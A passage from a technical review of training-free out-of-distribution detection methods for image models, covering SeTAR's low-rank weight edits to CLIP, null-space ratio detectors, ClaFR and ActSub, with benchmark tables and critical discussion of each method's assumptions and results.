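5. After the bottom image layer, do the same for the text network from top to bottom.

The search needs only 192 trial edits and does not revisit any layer. On ImageNet, it took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Scoring then uses MCM or GL-MCM as before, but with the edited model.

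Li and colleagues report how much the search removed from each layer in one ImageNet run. It removed 15% of the components (about 115 of 768) from each of the top two image layers, none from the next six, 5% from one lower layer and 15% from the bottom layer. In the text network, it removed between 5% and 25% from each of six layers. The search left 14 of the 24 matrices intact, so by its criterion the small components are not noise in every layer.

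### Background patches in place of outliers

With no OOD images to test on, the search cannot measure detection directly. It minimizes a loss taken from *LoCoOp* (2023), a method that trains better text prompts for CLIP:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is low when CLIP gives the correct class a high probability. The second uses patches of familiar images as stand-ins for outliers. For each patch, the method ranks all the classes by how well they match it. If the image's true class is not among the top $K_{\text{top}}$ (300 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes), the patch counts as unrelated. In a photograph of a dog, a patch of grass might match 600 other classes better than it matches the dog's breed. About 39% of patches counted as unrelated in the published run.

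For these patches, the second term is the negative entropy of the class probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = \sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

This is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so it favours cuts that make background patches look like no particular class. The patches are imperfect stand-ins for unknown objects because background can help identify a class. *LoCoOp* points out that grass can be useful evidence that an animal is a dog. A background patch from a familiar photograph may also have little in common with a whole image of an unknown object.

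Most of SeTAR's improvement remains when the background term is weakened or removed. On ImageNet with MCM, reducing the term's weight $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.01 kept about three quarters of the improvement in FPR95. On Pascal-VOC, a set of photographs with several objects in each, the classification loss alone gave an FPR95 of 32.95%, against 32.46% for the full loss and 37.24% for the unedited model. (The paper's text and formula differ on which extreme value of $K_{\text{top}}$ switches off the background term, but both extremes gave 32.95%.) Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from cuts that make CLIP better at classifying familiar images.

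Raising the background term's weight $\lambda$ above 0.10, the value Li and colleagues used on ImageNet, made detection worse. At $\lambda = 0.15$, the ImageNet FPR95 was 42.65%, close to the unedited model's 43.09%, and at 0.30 it was 43.70%. The search can't be used to set $\lambda$, because losses computed with different weights are not comparable. Of the seven values they tried, 0.10 also had the lowest FPR95 on the test outliers, so the headline figure may be slightly optimistic. But the value tuned for Pascal-VOC still gave 40.91% on ImageNet.

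### What the search needs from the user

SeTAR is training-free, but it does not rely on the weights alone, because labelled images determine the cuts. Li and colleagues used 1,000 training images for ImageNet, one per class, and 94 for Pascal-VOC. Both parts of the loss require the labels.

MCM by itself needs only the class names, so SeTAR has a data advantage over it. A fairer comparison is with LoCoOp trained on one labelled image per class, which had an FPR95 of 40.17% and an AUROC of 91.53%, compared with 40.24% and 91.05% for SeTAR. Deleting components thus did almost as well as gradient training on the same amount of data. Training makes better use of more data, though, and LoCoOp's FPR95 fell to 33.98% with 16 images per class.

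### The 2024 results

Each table cell gives the average FPR95 followed by the average AUROC, in percent. The ImageNet rows use iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as outliers. The Pascal-VOC rows add two more outlier sets, and each familiar Pascal-VOC image contains one of 14 known classes along with at least one unknown object. Swin is a transformer that classifies ImageNet images without a text network, so Li and colleagues searched only its image layers.

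| Familiar data | Model and score | Unedited | SeTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP-base, MCM | 43.09 / 90.74 | 40.24 / 91.05 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-base, GL-MCM | 35.29 / 90.86 | 33.12 / 91.32 |
| ImageNet | CLIP-large, MCM | 37.19 / 91.73 | 36.26 / 91.92 |
| Pascal-VOC | CLIP-base, MCM | 37.24 / 92.98 | 32.46 / 93.74 |
| Pascal-VOC | CLIP-base, GL-MCM | 29.44 / 93.88 | 23.86 / 94.87 |
| Pascal-VOC | CLIP-large, GL-MCM | 43.96 / 92.45 | 31.12 / 94.00 |
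| ImageNet | Swin, softmax confidence | 59.25 / 84.12 | 56.05 / 85.77 |
| ImageNet | Swin, energy | 65.01 / 76.10 | 51.61 / 84.42 |

Every average improved, but the amounts varied widely. On ImageNet with MCM, the edit caught about three more outliers in every hundred on average. Nearly half of that improvement came from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 32.07% to 26.92%. The gain on the near-OOD set SSB-Hard was only about one point.

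More than 60% of the larger average gain on Pascal-VOC with GL-MCM came from one outlier dataset, Textures, where FPR95 fell from 41.61% to 20.35%. On iNaturalist, SUN and Places, FPR95 fell by about one point or less.

The energy score on Swin improved most, by more than 13 points. It had the worst baseline in the table, well behind softmax confidence on the same network, but moved ahead of it after the edit. AUROC also rose by more than eight points, so the improvement isn't confined to one threshold. Since the search never used the energy score, this is some of the better evidence that the cuts do more than tune a single scoring rule.

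SeTAR added little on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. ResNet-50 has no patch features to compare with class names, so Li and colleagues searched with the classification loss alone and combined the edit with ASH, the detector that prunes and rescales activations. The average FPR95 was 22.38%, against 22.73% for the best version of ASH without the edit. They took the ASH figure from its original paper. When they reran unedited MCM, its FPR95 was 43.09% instead of the published 42.74%. Both differences are 0.35 points, so rerunning alone could account for the improvement over ASH.

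The edit barely affects classification. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 64.07% to 63.97%, so users can run a single edited model for both classification and detection.

A change to the scoring formula can matter as much as the weight edit. Miyai and colleagues report that halving the weight of the local score raised GL-MCM's AUROC on ImageNet from 90.83% to 91.51%. SeTAR reached 91.32% with the local score at full weight, though it had a better FPR95, at 33.12% against 35.25%.

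### Which matrices to cut, and in what order

Li and colleagues compared six types of matrix in each transformer layer, four from attention and two from the feed-forward block. Searching over the up matrices, the first of the two feed-forward matrices, gave the best average FPR95 and AUROC on both ImageNet and Pascal-VOC. This agrees with LASER, where the largest gains also came from the first feed-forward matrix. However, the comparison used results on the benchmark outliers, so OOD data influenced the design even though the search itself uses none.

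They left the final projection matrix of each network unedited for a similar reason. Editing these matrices as well raised the ImageNet FPR95 with MCM from 40.24% to 41.79%, but slightly lowered the Pascal-VOC FPR95 with GL-MCM, from 23.86% to 23.34%.

The search order noticeably affected the results. One alternative considers every layer and every cut at each step before choosing the best. It takes many more trials but did worse on ImageNet with MCM, at 41.99%, losing more than half of SeTAR's gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to locally optimal choices that do not lead to the best final result. Another possibility is that the loss is only a rough guide to detection, so optimizing it harder doesn't reliably help. Alternating between image and text layers gave 40.55% on ImageNet and beat SeTAR's order on Pascal-VOC with GL-MCM, at 22.87%.

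Cutting the text layers directly tests how well the loss tracks detection. The search finishes the image layers first, so the version with only image-layer edits is the same model before the text cuts. In the published ImageNet run, the text cuts reduced the loss from 0.640 to 0.615, but the FPR95 with MCM moved only from 40.27% to 40.24%, and the AUROC fell from 91.24% to 91.05%. With GL-MCM, both measures got slightly worse. The text cuts did help on Pascal-VOC, lowering the FPR95 with GL-MCM by about one point.

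None of these comparisons settles whether the deleted components are noise. The search selects whichever cuts lower the loss, and a search over any large set of small edits might find some that do. Li and colleagues controlled for this by running the same search on large or random components, and removing small components worked better on average.

The SeTAR paper also tests SeTAR+FT, which freezes the large components and retrains the small ones. On ImageNet with MCM, its FPR95 was 38.77%, which is lower, and so better, than with deletion. SeTAR+FT requires training, but it shows that the directions SeTAR deletes can hold useful information after further training.

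### Comparisons with newer detectors

Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026) compare their detector, *GP-Adapter*, with SeTAR on ImageNet, but they reprint SeTAR's published figures rather than testing it independently. GP-Adapter is also training-free, and uses a few stored labelled images per class to estimate how uncertain CLIP's match to each class is. With 16 images per class, its average FPR95 was 36.04%, against SeTAR's 40.24%. Saito and colleagues list SeTAR as zero-shot, although SeTAR's search used one labelled image per class. With one to four images per class, GP-Adapter did about as well as unedited MCM, so SeTAR may be the better choice when labelled images are that scarce.

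Detectors that update during testing can improve on MCM by much more than SeTAR does. *OODD* (2025) adds a dictionary that changes as test images arrive. Combined with MCM on ImageNet, it had an FPR95 of 2.22% on iNaturalist, 21.49% on SUN and 30.69% on Textures, compared with SeTAR's 26.92%, 35.57% and 55.83%. SeTAR was ahead only on Places, at 42.64% against 44.76%. SeTAR's advantage is that its edit is fixed before any test image arrives, so an image's score doesn't depend on earlier images.

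## Measuring how much of a feature vector the classifier ignores

RankWeight and SeTAR edit a network's weights and score images with the edited network. Other detectors leave the weights unchanged and measure how each feature vector $h$ splits between the head's row space, which the head uses, and its null space, which the head ignores. These detectors are based on the assumption that familiar images have a larger share of their feature vector in the row space.

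If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the row space, the share in use is

$$R(h) = \frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|}$$

This ratio is 1 when the head uses the whole vector and 0 when it ignores all of it. The small example layer, with singular values 3 and 1, ignores its third feature. $R$ is 0.41 for the input (1, 2, 5) and 0.004 for (1, 2, 500). The two inputs have the same logits and energy score, so only $R$ distinguishes them.

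### Null Space Analysis

*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) proposed $R$ as an outlier score. The idea starts from the fact that a layer is insensitive to changes in its null space. The paper illustrates this with an image that looks heavily corrupted to a person but that the network can't distinguish from the original.

The algebra is exact for a single layer. In deeper networks, because of the nonlinear steps, the features of two images added together are not the sum of their separate features. The difference between the two feature vectors that reach the layer must therefore lie in the null space.

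For a weight matrix $W$ with independent rows, the projection is

$$P = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W$$

Cook and colleagues describe the formula as projecting onto the column space, but with their layout of $W$ it projects onto the row space. The detector computes $R$ alongside the ordinary output and flags an input as an outlier if $R$ falls below a threshold.

The original method is not training-free, because it also adds a term to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

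$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{l} \frac{\|P_l\, x_l\|}{\|x_l\|}$$

The sum runs over the fully connected layers, and $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$. The sign of the added term looks wrong. Training minimizes the loss, so with a positive $\lambda$ (0.1 in the experiments) the term lowers $R$ on familiar data, but the test procedure treats a low $R$ as evidence of an outlier. Training would have to subtract the term to be consistent with the test.

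Cook and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by treating some of the ten classes as known and the rest as outliers. They took features from a WideResNet, a convolutional image classifier, and trained a small fully connected network on the known classes. The extra term barely changed classification accuracy. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, the method beat several standalone outlier detectors but lost to three others, all of which compare an input with nearby data points. The test was easier than a real deployment because the WideResNet had learned from labelled images of the outlier classes too.

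Cook's dissertation, *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections* (2025), continues the work and still describes a method that both measures and controls the projections.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a training-free version, computing $R$ on BiT, a published ResNet variant trained on ImageNet. The only adjustment is to shift the features so that the head's constants disappear. With Textures as the outliers, $R$ had an AUROC of 95.50%, compared with 81.09% for energy. It did much worse on iNaturalist, with an AUROC below 76.76%, compared with 84.47% for energy. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that $R$ contains no information about which class an image resembles, and that telling iNaturalist species from ImageNet classes depends on such fine distinctions.

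### The blind spot in the energy score

$R$ is worth measuring because, as FEVER-OOD points out, two feature vectors have the same energy if their difference lies in the null space. The number of ignored directions depends on the network and the task. Isaac-Medina and colleagues used a WideResNet with 128 features, whose head ignores 118 directions with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 28 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

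They propose three remedies, all of which require training:

- **Fewer features.** An extra linear layer before the head reduces the features to a smaller number $r$.
- **A larger smallest singular value.** A penalty of $\lambda/\sigma_{\min}$ makes the head respond more strongly along its weakest direction.
- **More even singular values.** A penalty of $\lambda\,\sigma_1/\sigma_{\min}$ makes the head respond more equally in all the directions it uses.

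Isaac-Medina and colleagues added these to detectors that already train on synthetic outliers. VOS creates the outliers as feature vectors, and Dream-OOD uses an image generator to create them as pictures. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both as percentages averaged over five runs. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Detector | Original | With remedy | Remedy |
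|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | 33.66 / 92.15 | 28.22 / 94.78 | 96 features, $\sigma_{\min}$ penalty |
| CIFAR-100 | Dream-OOD | 50.96 / 88.06 | 42.77 / 89.98 | 100 features |
| ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD | 39.33 / 91.84 | 36.50 / 92.74 | 100 features, $\sigma_{\min}$ penalty |

The null space may not be the reason for these improvements. The best CIFAR-10 version still has a head that ignores at least 86 of its 96 input directions. Reducing the features to ten, which leaves a full-rank head with no null space, raised the FPR95 of VOS from 33.66% to 37.61%, although the AUROC rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, where the null space was much smaller, removing it lowered the FPR95 of VOS from 71.01% to 68.65%. If the null space caused most of the errors, removing the larger one on CIFAR-10 should have helped more. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that VOS performs worse when it has too few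 dimensions in which to create its outliers.

The extra layer is linear, so it and the head together act as one matrix, whose rank cannot exceed the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, that matrix still ignores at least 118 of the 128 original feature directions. The ignored directions are now in the extra layer's input instead of the head's, and any improvement has to come from how the network trains with the layer in place.

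The penalty on $\sigma_{\min}$ can also worsen detection. Used alone on ImageNet-100, it raised the FPR95 from 39.33% to 65.25%, possibly because it disturbed a pretrained head. These results don't affect the algebra, but the experiments don't establish how many real outliers fall in the blind spot.

### ClaFR keeps the head's main directions

ClaFR, short for classifier-based feature reconstruction, needs neither training nor stored data. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build it from the head's weights alone:

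1. Compute the SVD of the head's weight matrix, which gives singular values $\sigma_i$ and feature directions $v_i$.
2. Find the smallest $m$ for which the $m$ largest singular values add up to more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. The usual $\alpha$ is 90%.
3. Put the directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ into a matrix $V_m$, one per column.
4. For each test image, take the feature vector $z$ that enters the head and scale it to length one.
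5. Score the image by the length of its projection, $S = \|V_m^\top z\|$. A low score suggests an outlier.

The first three steps run once per network. Scoring then took about 0.012 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.26 milliseconds for a nearest-neighbour detector that searches stored training features. Storage fell from about 20 GiB to 12 MiB.

The paper calls $\alpha$ the cumulative explained variance, but its algorithm sums the singular values, while variance would normally involve their squares. For the same $\alpha$, the paper's rule never keeps fewer directions than a rule based on squares, and usually keeps more. In the small example layer, the largest singular value makes up 75% of the sum but 90% of the sum of squares.

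If $m$ is large enough to include every non-zero singular value and the features have length one, the ClaFR score is exactly $R$. At 90%, ClaFR also counts the head's weakest directions as ignored. It uses the singular values only to decide which directions to keep, then weights those directions equally, even though the head amplifies $v_1$ more than $v_m$.

Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that the head has learned only from familiar data, so its main directions lack information about unfamiliar features. Projecting onto those directions should therefore remove more of an unfamiliar feature vector than of a familiar one.

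### When projected length matches reconstruction error

The name ClaFR refers to reconstruction error, the distance between a feature vector and its projection. The projection and the remainder are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\|z\|^2 = \|V_m^\top z\|^2 + \|z - V_m V_m^\top z\|^2$$

The reconstruction error is $e = \sqrt{\|z\|^2 - S^2}$, where $S$ is the length of the feature vector $z$'s projection. If every feature vector has length one, then $e = \sqrt{1 - S^2}$, which falls as $S$ rises. Ranking images from longest to shortest projection then gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest error, so both scores have the same AUROC and FPR95.

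The two rankings can disagree when the vectors have different lengths. Suppose ClaFR keeps the first two axes of a three-dimensional feature space. The vector (1, 0, 0) has a projected length of 1 and a reconstruction error of 0, while (3, 0, 4) has a projected length of 3 and an error of 4. The second vector looks more familiar by projected length, but the first does by reconstruction error. Scaling both vectors to length one changes the second's projected length to 0.6 and its error to 0.8, so the first looks more familiar by both measures.

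The published algorithm doesn't make clear whether to score the scaled vector or the original. Its first line computes the scaled vector, $\hat z$, but its last line scores the original, $z$. The most likely explanation is that the last line is missing a hat, since the first line would otherwise serve no purpose and the paper treats the two scores as equivalent. The printed formulas don't show which version produced the results.

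The difference matters because the unscaled score is higher for longer feature vectors, whatever their direction, and length can depend on things unrelated to whether an image is familiar. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) examines networks trained on data in which some classes have far fewer images than others. In several of these networks, the features of rare classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of common classes.

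### ClaFR's results

Wang, Lu and colleagues report that ClaFR averaged an AUROC of 89.32% and an FPR95 of 41.82% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although the five AUROCs behind the first figure average 89.22%. The best competing averages were an AUROC of 86.99% for NECO, a detector based on PCA, and an FPR95 of 48.76% for ASH. On MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, ClaFR averaged an AUROC of 83.63% and an FPR95 of 54.21%, narrowly beating ASH on AUROC and the nearest-neighbour detector on FPR95.

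The table compares ClaFR with energy, giving FPR95 and then AUROC. ImageNet-O contains images that its makers selected because they fool detectors.

| Outliers | ResNet-50, energy | ResNet-50, ClaFR | MobileNet, energy | MobileNet, ClaFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 47.05 / 88.91 | 43.51 / 90.06 | 65.10 / 82.01 | 43.02 / 89.02 |
| iNaturalist | 25.99 / 94.17 | 27.45 / 95.37 | 66.23 / 85.21 | 46.28 / 89.16 |
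| Places | 51.14 / 82.70 | 48.81 / 86.58 | 69.15 / 78.31 | 55.72 / 82.62 |
| Textures | 39.32 / 88.89 | 17.27 / 95.66 | 62.24 / 80.55 | 42.01 / 88.68 |
| ImageNet-O | 85.35 / 70.38 | 72.05 / 78.42 | 94.65 / 49.18 | 84.06 / 68.71 |

On ResNet-50, almost 90% of the total improvement in FPR95 came from Textures and ImageNet-O. This fits Wang, Li and colleagues' finding that, on BiT, detectors using only the logits did poorly on the same two sets. They also warn that many SUN and Places images are indistinguishable from ImageNet ones, which limits any detector's measured performance on those sets.

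MobileNet doesn't follow this pattern. Its FPR95 improved by 10 to 22 points on every set, although its head has a much smaller null space. With 1,280 features and 1,000 classes, a full-rank head ignores 280 directions, compared with 1,048 for ResNet-50. Energy was a much weaker baseline on MobileNet, so there was more room for improvement.

The two networks also differ in their training. MobileNet uses the official weights, but Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 themselves with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. This training could itself concentrate familiar features in a few directions, so the MobileNet result is the better guide to how ClaFR performs on a downloaded network.

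The tests on the smaller CIFAR datasets used a ResNet-34, also trained contrastively. The outliers were the other CIFAR dataset and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ClaFR had the best average AUROC, at 96.29%, but its FPR95 of 23.49% was worse than ASH's 21.19%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ClaFR had the best AUROC, at 82.82%, and the best FPR95, at 68.41%.

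ClaFR's improvement in average FPR95 over energy came entirely from the house-number images. When the outliers came from the other CIFAR dataset, whose images are similar to the familiar ones, ClaFR had a better AUROC than energy but a slightly worse FPR95. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it missed 87.51% of the CIFAR-10 images, while energy missed 84.75%.

ClaFR's one setting, $\alpha$, needs little tuning. On ResNet-50, detection stayed consistently good for values between about 80% and 95%. This is useful for someone with no outliers to tune on, but the experiment varied only how many of the largest components to keep. A stricter test would keep the same number of directions, chosen at random or from the other end of the spectrum.

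### Do unfamiliar features avoid the main directions?

The ordinary classification loss doesn't directly encourage familiar features to stay in the row space, because it depends on the features only through the logits, and so a large null-space part doesn't increase the loss. If familiar features do align with the head's main directions, some other effect of training must be responsible.

Even random features have some length in the row space, because a random vector in $d$ dimensions has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length in any given $k$-dimensional subspace. For a ResNet-50 head of rank 1,000, that fraction is 49%, so $R$ is about 0.70. For a network with 512 features and ten classes, it is 2%, and $R$ is about 0.14. The value of $R$ therefore means little unless it differs between familiar and unfamiliar images.

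The AUROC of $R$ measures how well the premise holds. BiT's AUROC of 95.50% on Textures supports the premise strongly, but the AUROC on iNaturalist, which is below 76.76%, supports it much less. ClaFR's AUROCs measure the same thing only if they come from scaled features. If they do, the premise holds well for most outliers on the contrastive ResNet-50 but less well for CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 network, where the AUROC was 75.29%.

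Much of the other evidence concerns the directions along which training features vary, found with PCA. On BiT, the average length of the PCA residual was 8.16 for Textures but 4.65 for iNaturalist. ViM, which uses this residual, had one of its weaker results on iNaturalist. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that unfamiliar features tend to lie along directions of low variance in the familiar data. NECO uses the same ratio as $R$, with PCA directions in place of the head's. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that NECO relies on the observation that unfamiliar features become nearly perpendicular to the familiar ones by the end of training.

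None of this necessarily applies to directions taken from the weights. Zöngür and colleagues found that the weakest direction an ordinary ResNet-50 head uses overlaps most with the direction along which training features vary most. ClaFR would discard that weak direction, along with some of the main variation in familiar images.

Some researchers use training to make the premise true. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains a network to keep familiar features in the row space, on the expectation that unfamiliar ones will fall mostly in the null space. Because of this training, its results can't show that an ordinary pretrained network's features are arranged this way.

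Peng and colleagues measured how much the features of familiar images vary within each class in the null space. The variation was often larger for rare classes than for common ones, so a detector that treats a large null-space part as suspicious could reject images from rare but familiar classes. Rare-class features are also longer, which may explain part of the difference because variance grows with the square of length. Features 1.13 to 1.49 times as long would have 1.28 to 2.22 times the variance, and scaling all features to length one would remove that effect.

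Peng and colleagues conclude that evidence of unfamiliarity can lie in either part of the feature vector. Their own detector scales the whole vector to length one and compares it with the average features of each class. This gives it access to the null space, but that doesn't guarantee better detection. On a simply trained network with ten unevenly sized classes, the detector's AUROC was 85.67%, about the same as energy's 85.06%. On a network trained with a more specialized method, energy did better, with 90.17% against 86.78%.

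ViM subtracts the energy score from a rescaled PCA residual, so higher values mean less familiar inputs. On BiT, the average AUROC was 78.48% for energy, 84.14% for the residual and 90.91% for ViM, so the two scores must detect partly different outliers. ViM needs training features to find its PCA directions, so a weights-only detector can't get this gain in the same form. Zöngür and colleagues get more out of the ignored part in another way, by comparing it with stored training examples instead of only measuring its length.

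Some networks have no null space to measure. The transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its head has full rank, every feature direction affects the logits and $R$ is 1 for every image. ClaFR could still produce varying scores by dropping the weakest directions, but the classifier uses those directions too.

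## Comparing inputs with training data along directions set by the weights

The null-space detectors in the previous section measure only the relative length of the ignored part of a feature vector. Two images can have ignored parts of equal length that point in different directions. Suppose a head ignores two feature directions, and the ignored part is (3, 0) for most familiar images but (0, 3) for an outlier. If the vectors are otherwise identical, the ratio $R$ is the same for both, but comparing the outlier with stored familiar images would show the difference.

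Some detectors use the weights to choose the directions and use familiar images to learn what is normal along them. One of these, ActSub by Zöngür and colleagues, splits each feature vector into two parts and scores each part differently.

### How ActSub splits a feature vector

ActSub computes the SVD of the head's weight matrix and orders the right singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ by singular value, with the null-space directions last. It then cuts the list at some position $k$ and splits each feature vector $h$ accordingly:

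$$h_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i \le k} (v_i^\top h)\, v_i, \qquad h_{\text{ins}} = h - h_{\text{dec}}$$

Zöngür and colleagues call the first part decisive, because it largely determines the logits, and the second part insignificant. On ResNet-50, the insignificant part covers the whole null space and the directions that the head uses but amplifies least, including the one that raises all logits equally.

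ActSub chooses the $k$ that makes the two parts equally long on average over $N$ training images:

$$k = \arg\min_k \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \|h_{\text{ins}}^{(n)}\| - \|h_{\text{dec}}^{(n)}\| \Big) \right|$$

The printed formula has no absolute value, so its minimum would make every direction decisive, but the intended meaning is clear from the text. The two parts are perpendicular, so when they are equally long, each has about 71% of the whole vector's length. Zöngür and colleagues treat length as a rough measure of how much information each part contains.

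This rule requires familiar images but no outliers. When Zöngür and colleagues tried other length ratios on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, detection got worse whether they raised or lowered the ratio. With equal lengths, classification accuracy had already levelled off, so the directions beyond $k$ added little to the classifier's decisions.

### Comparing the insignificant parts

ActSub stores the insignificant parts of a random tenth of the training images, which is about 128,000 images for ImageNet. For each test image, it finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the image's own insignificant part. If $\bar c$ is the average of those similarities, the score is

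$$S_{\text{ins}} = -\log(1 - \bar c)$$

The logarithm spreads out values that would otherwise be close together. An average similarity of 0.90 gives a score of 2.3, and 0.99 gives 4.6. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so $S_{\text{ins}}$ contains none of the length information that $R$ measures.

The stored set can be much smaller. Zöngür and colleagues grouped the training vectors into clusters and kept only the cluster centres, about 1,300 vectors. The full detector's AUROC on far-OOD data fell only from 96.96% to 96.85%. Finding the centres still requires training images, but the user can discard them afterwards. Keeping only the centres also makes it harder to reconstruct any individual image.

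Zöngür and colleagues give two reasons why directions that the classification head barely uses should help with detection. First, training pushes features towards the directions that separate the known classes, and the trained network does the same to the features of unfamiliar images, so the two groups look alike along those directions. Second, the loss gives no gradient along directions that the head ignores, so they infer that the network keeps its random initial behaviour there. Random networks are known to produce features that can support difficult classification tasks.

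The algebra doesn't fully support the second reason. With a fixed head, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ lies entirely in the row space. But the head changes during training, so a direction that it ignores at the end may have affected the loss earlier. The earlier layers also produce both parts of the feature vector, so updating them to improve the decisive part will usually change the insignificant part too. The insignificant part could therefore contain a lot of learned information. One way to test this would be to repeat the comparison with features from an untrained network. If random features are enough, the results should be about as good.

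### Activation shaping on the decisive part

ActSub scores the decisive part by changing the feature values before they enter the head (activation shaping) and then computing the energy score. ReAct, one such shaping method, clips every value above a threshold because unfamiliar images tend to produce a few very large values.

ActSub normally uses SCALE, which its designers developed after finding that ASH works because it scales activations up and not because it sets many of them to zero. SCALE multiplies the whole feature vector by a single factor:

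$$h' = e^{r} h, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{j \in T} h_j}$$

Here $T$ is the set of largest features, such as the top 15%. Suppose there are four features and $T$ contains the top two. The vector (4, 3, 2, 1) has $r = 10/7$ and is multiplied by 4.2, while (9, 1, 0, 0) has $r = 1$ and is multiplied by only 2.7. SCALE therefore tends to give lower energy scores to images whose activation is concentrated in a few features.

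How well shaping works depends on the type of network. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) shows that unfamiliar images cause isolated spikes in the features of a convolutional network. In a vision transformer, the features of familiar and unfamiliar images are both spread symmetrically around zero and do not clearly differ. ASH performs close to chance on such a network.

ActSub removes the insignificant part before shaping, because feature vectors with identical logits can otherwise get different scores. Suppose a head has one logit, the sum of two features. The vectors (2, 2) and (4, 0) both give a logit of 4. Clipping at 3 leaves the first vector unchanged but turns the second into (3, 0), which lowers its logit to 3. Projecting both vectors onto the decisive direction before clipping turns them both into (2, 2), so clipping gives the same result for each.

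Zöngür and colleagues regard the unequal treatment as interference, but it could be useful if unfamiliar images are the ones with lopsided features like (4, 0). Experiments are needed to show whether the projection helps.

After shaping, ActSub computes the energy score $S_{\text{dec}}$ from the decisive directions and multiplies the two scores:

$$S = S_{\text{ins}}^{\lambda} \cdot S_{\text{dec}}$$

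The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison with training data affects the final score, and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. Suppose two images both have a decisive score of 12, but their average cosine similarities are 0.95 and 0.80. With $\lambda = 2$, their final scores are about 108 and 31.

Choosing $\lambda$ requires examples of outliers. For the main ImageNet tests, Zöngür and colleagues used the near-OOD set NINCO as validation data. They chose $\lambda = 2$ for ResNet-50, 1 for a vision transformer and 0.5 for MobileNet, so a user with a new network can't just copy the value. To tune SCALE, they also added stylised pictures of the ImageNet classes to the familiar data, so that the decisive score would depend more on an image's content than on its style.

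### ActSub's results on ResNet-50

Zöngür and colleagues tested ActSub on a standard published ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each table cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent. CoRP is a detector based on a nonlinear form of PCA. The table shows results for the version of CoRP that also uses activation shaping. For comparison, plain energy averaged an FPR95 of 58.41% and an AUROC of 86.17% on the same four outlier sets.

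| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 9.50 / 98.17 | 23.27 / 95.02 | 34.51 / 92.26 | 12.93 / 97.37 | 20.05 / 95.71 |
| CoRP | 10.77 / 97.85 | 18.70 / 95.75 | 28.69 / 93.13 | 12.57 / 97.21 | 17.68 / 95.98 |
| ActSub, insignificant part only | 42.80 / 91.77 | 56.71 / 87.43 | 69.23 / 82.08 | 8.53 / 98.33 | 44.32 / 89.90 |
| ActSub, decisive part only | 6.71 / 98.67 | 15.16 / 96.48 | 21.95 / 95.05 | 43.48 / 89.09 | 21.82 / 94.80 |
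| ActSub | 7.19 / 98.51 | 16.73 / 96.40 | 25.64 / 94.40 | 11.01 / 97.66 | 15.14 / 96.74 |

ActSub had an average AUROC of 96.74% and an FPR95 of 15.14%, compared with 95.71% and 20.05% for SCALE. Almost 80% of the improvement in FPR95 came from SUN and Places. On those two datasets and iNaturalist, the decisive part alone did better than the full detector, so adding the comparison with training data made detection slightly worse there.

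On Textures, however, adding the insignificant part to the decisive part reduced the share of missed images from 43.48% to 11.01%. Without this reduction, ActSub's average FPR95 would have been worse than SCALE's.

ActSub beat CoRP by only about 2.5 points of FPR95. Zöngür and colleagues say their results are the best on all four sets, but a version of CoRP without shaping missed only 9.02% of the Textures images.

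They also combined SCALE with a nearest-neighbour comparison of whole feature vectors, which gave an average FPR95 of 20.57%, slightly worse than SCALE alone. Adding stored training examples therefore does not by itself explain ActSub's improvement, and the split into two parts seems to matter.

### Which part is better for comparing directions

Zöngür and colleagues computed the same cosine score on different parts of the feature vector to find out where comparison with training data works best. With iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD data, the AUROC was 92.74% for the insignificant part, 87.77% for the whole vector and 76.34% for the decisive part. On near-OOD data, the insignificant part performed worst of the three.

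Despite the 76.34%, the decisive part does contain useful information about far-OOD inputs. Shaping and energy got an AUROC of 93.58% from it, slightly better than the cosine score got from the insignificant part. But comparing *directions* with training examples works poorly in the decisive part, which fits the argument that training makes familiar and unfamiliar features look alike there. When Zöngür and colleagues used cosine similarity on the decisive part within the full detector, the AUROC fell from 96.96% to 92.47%, lower than with no comparison.

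### Weights or data as the source of directions

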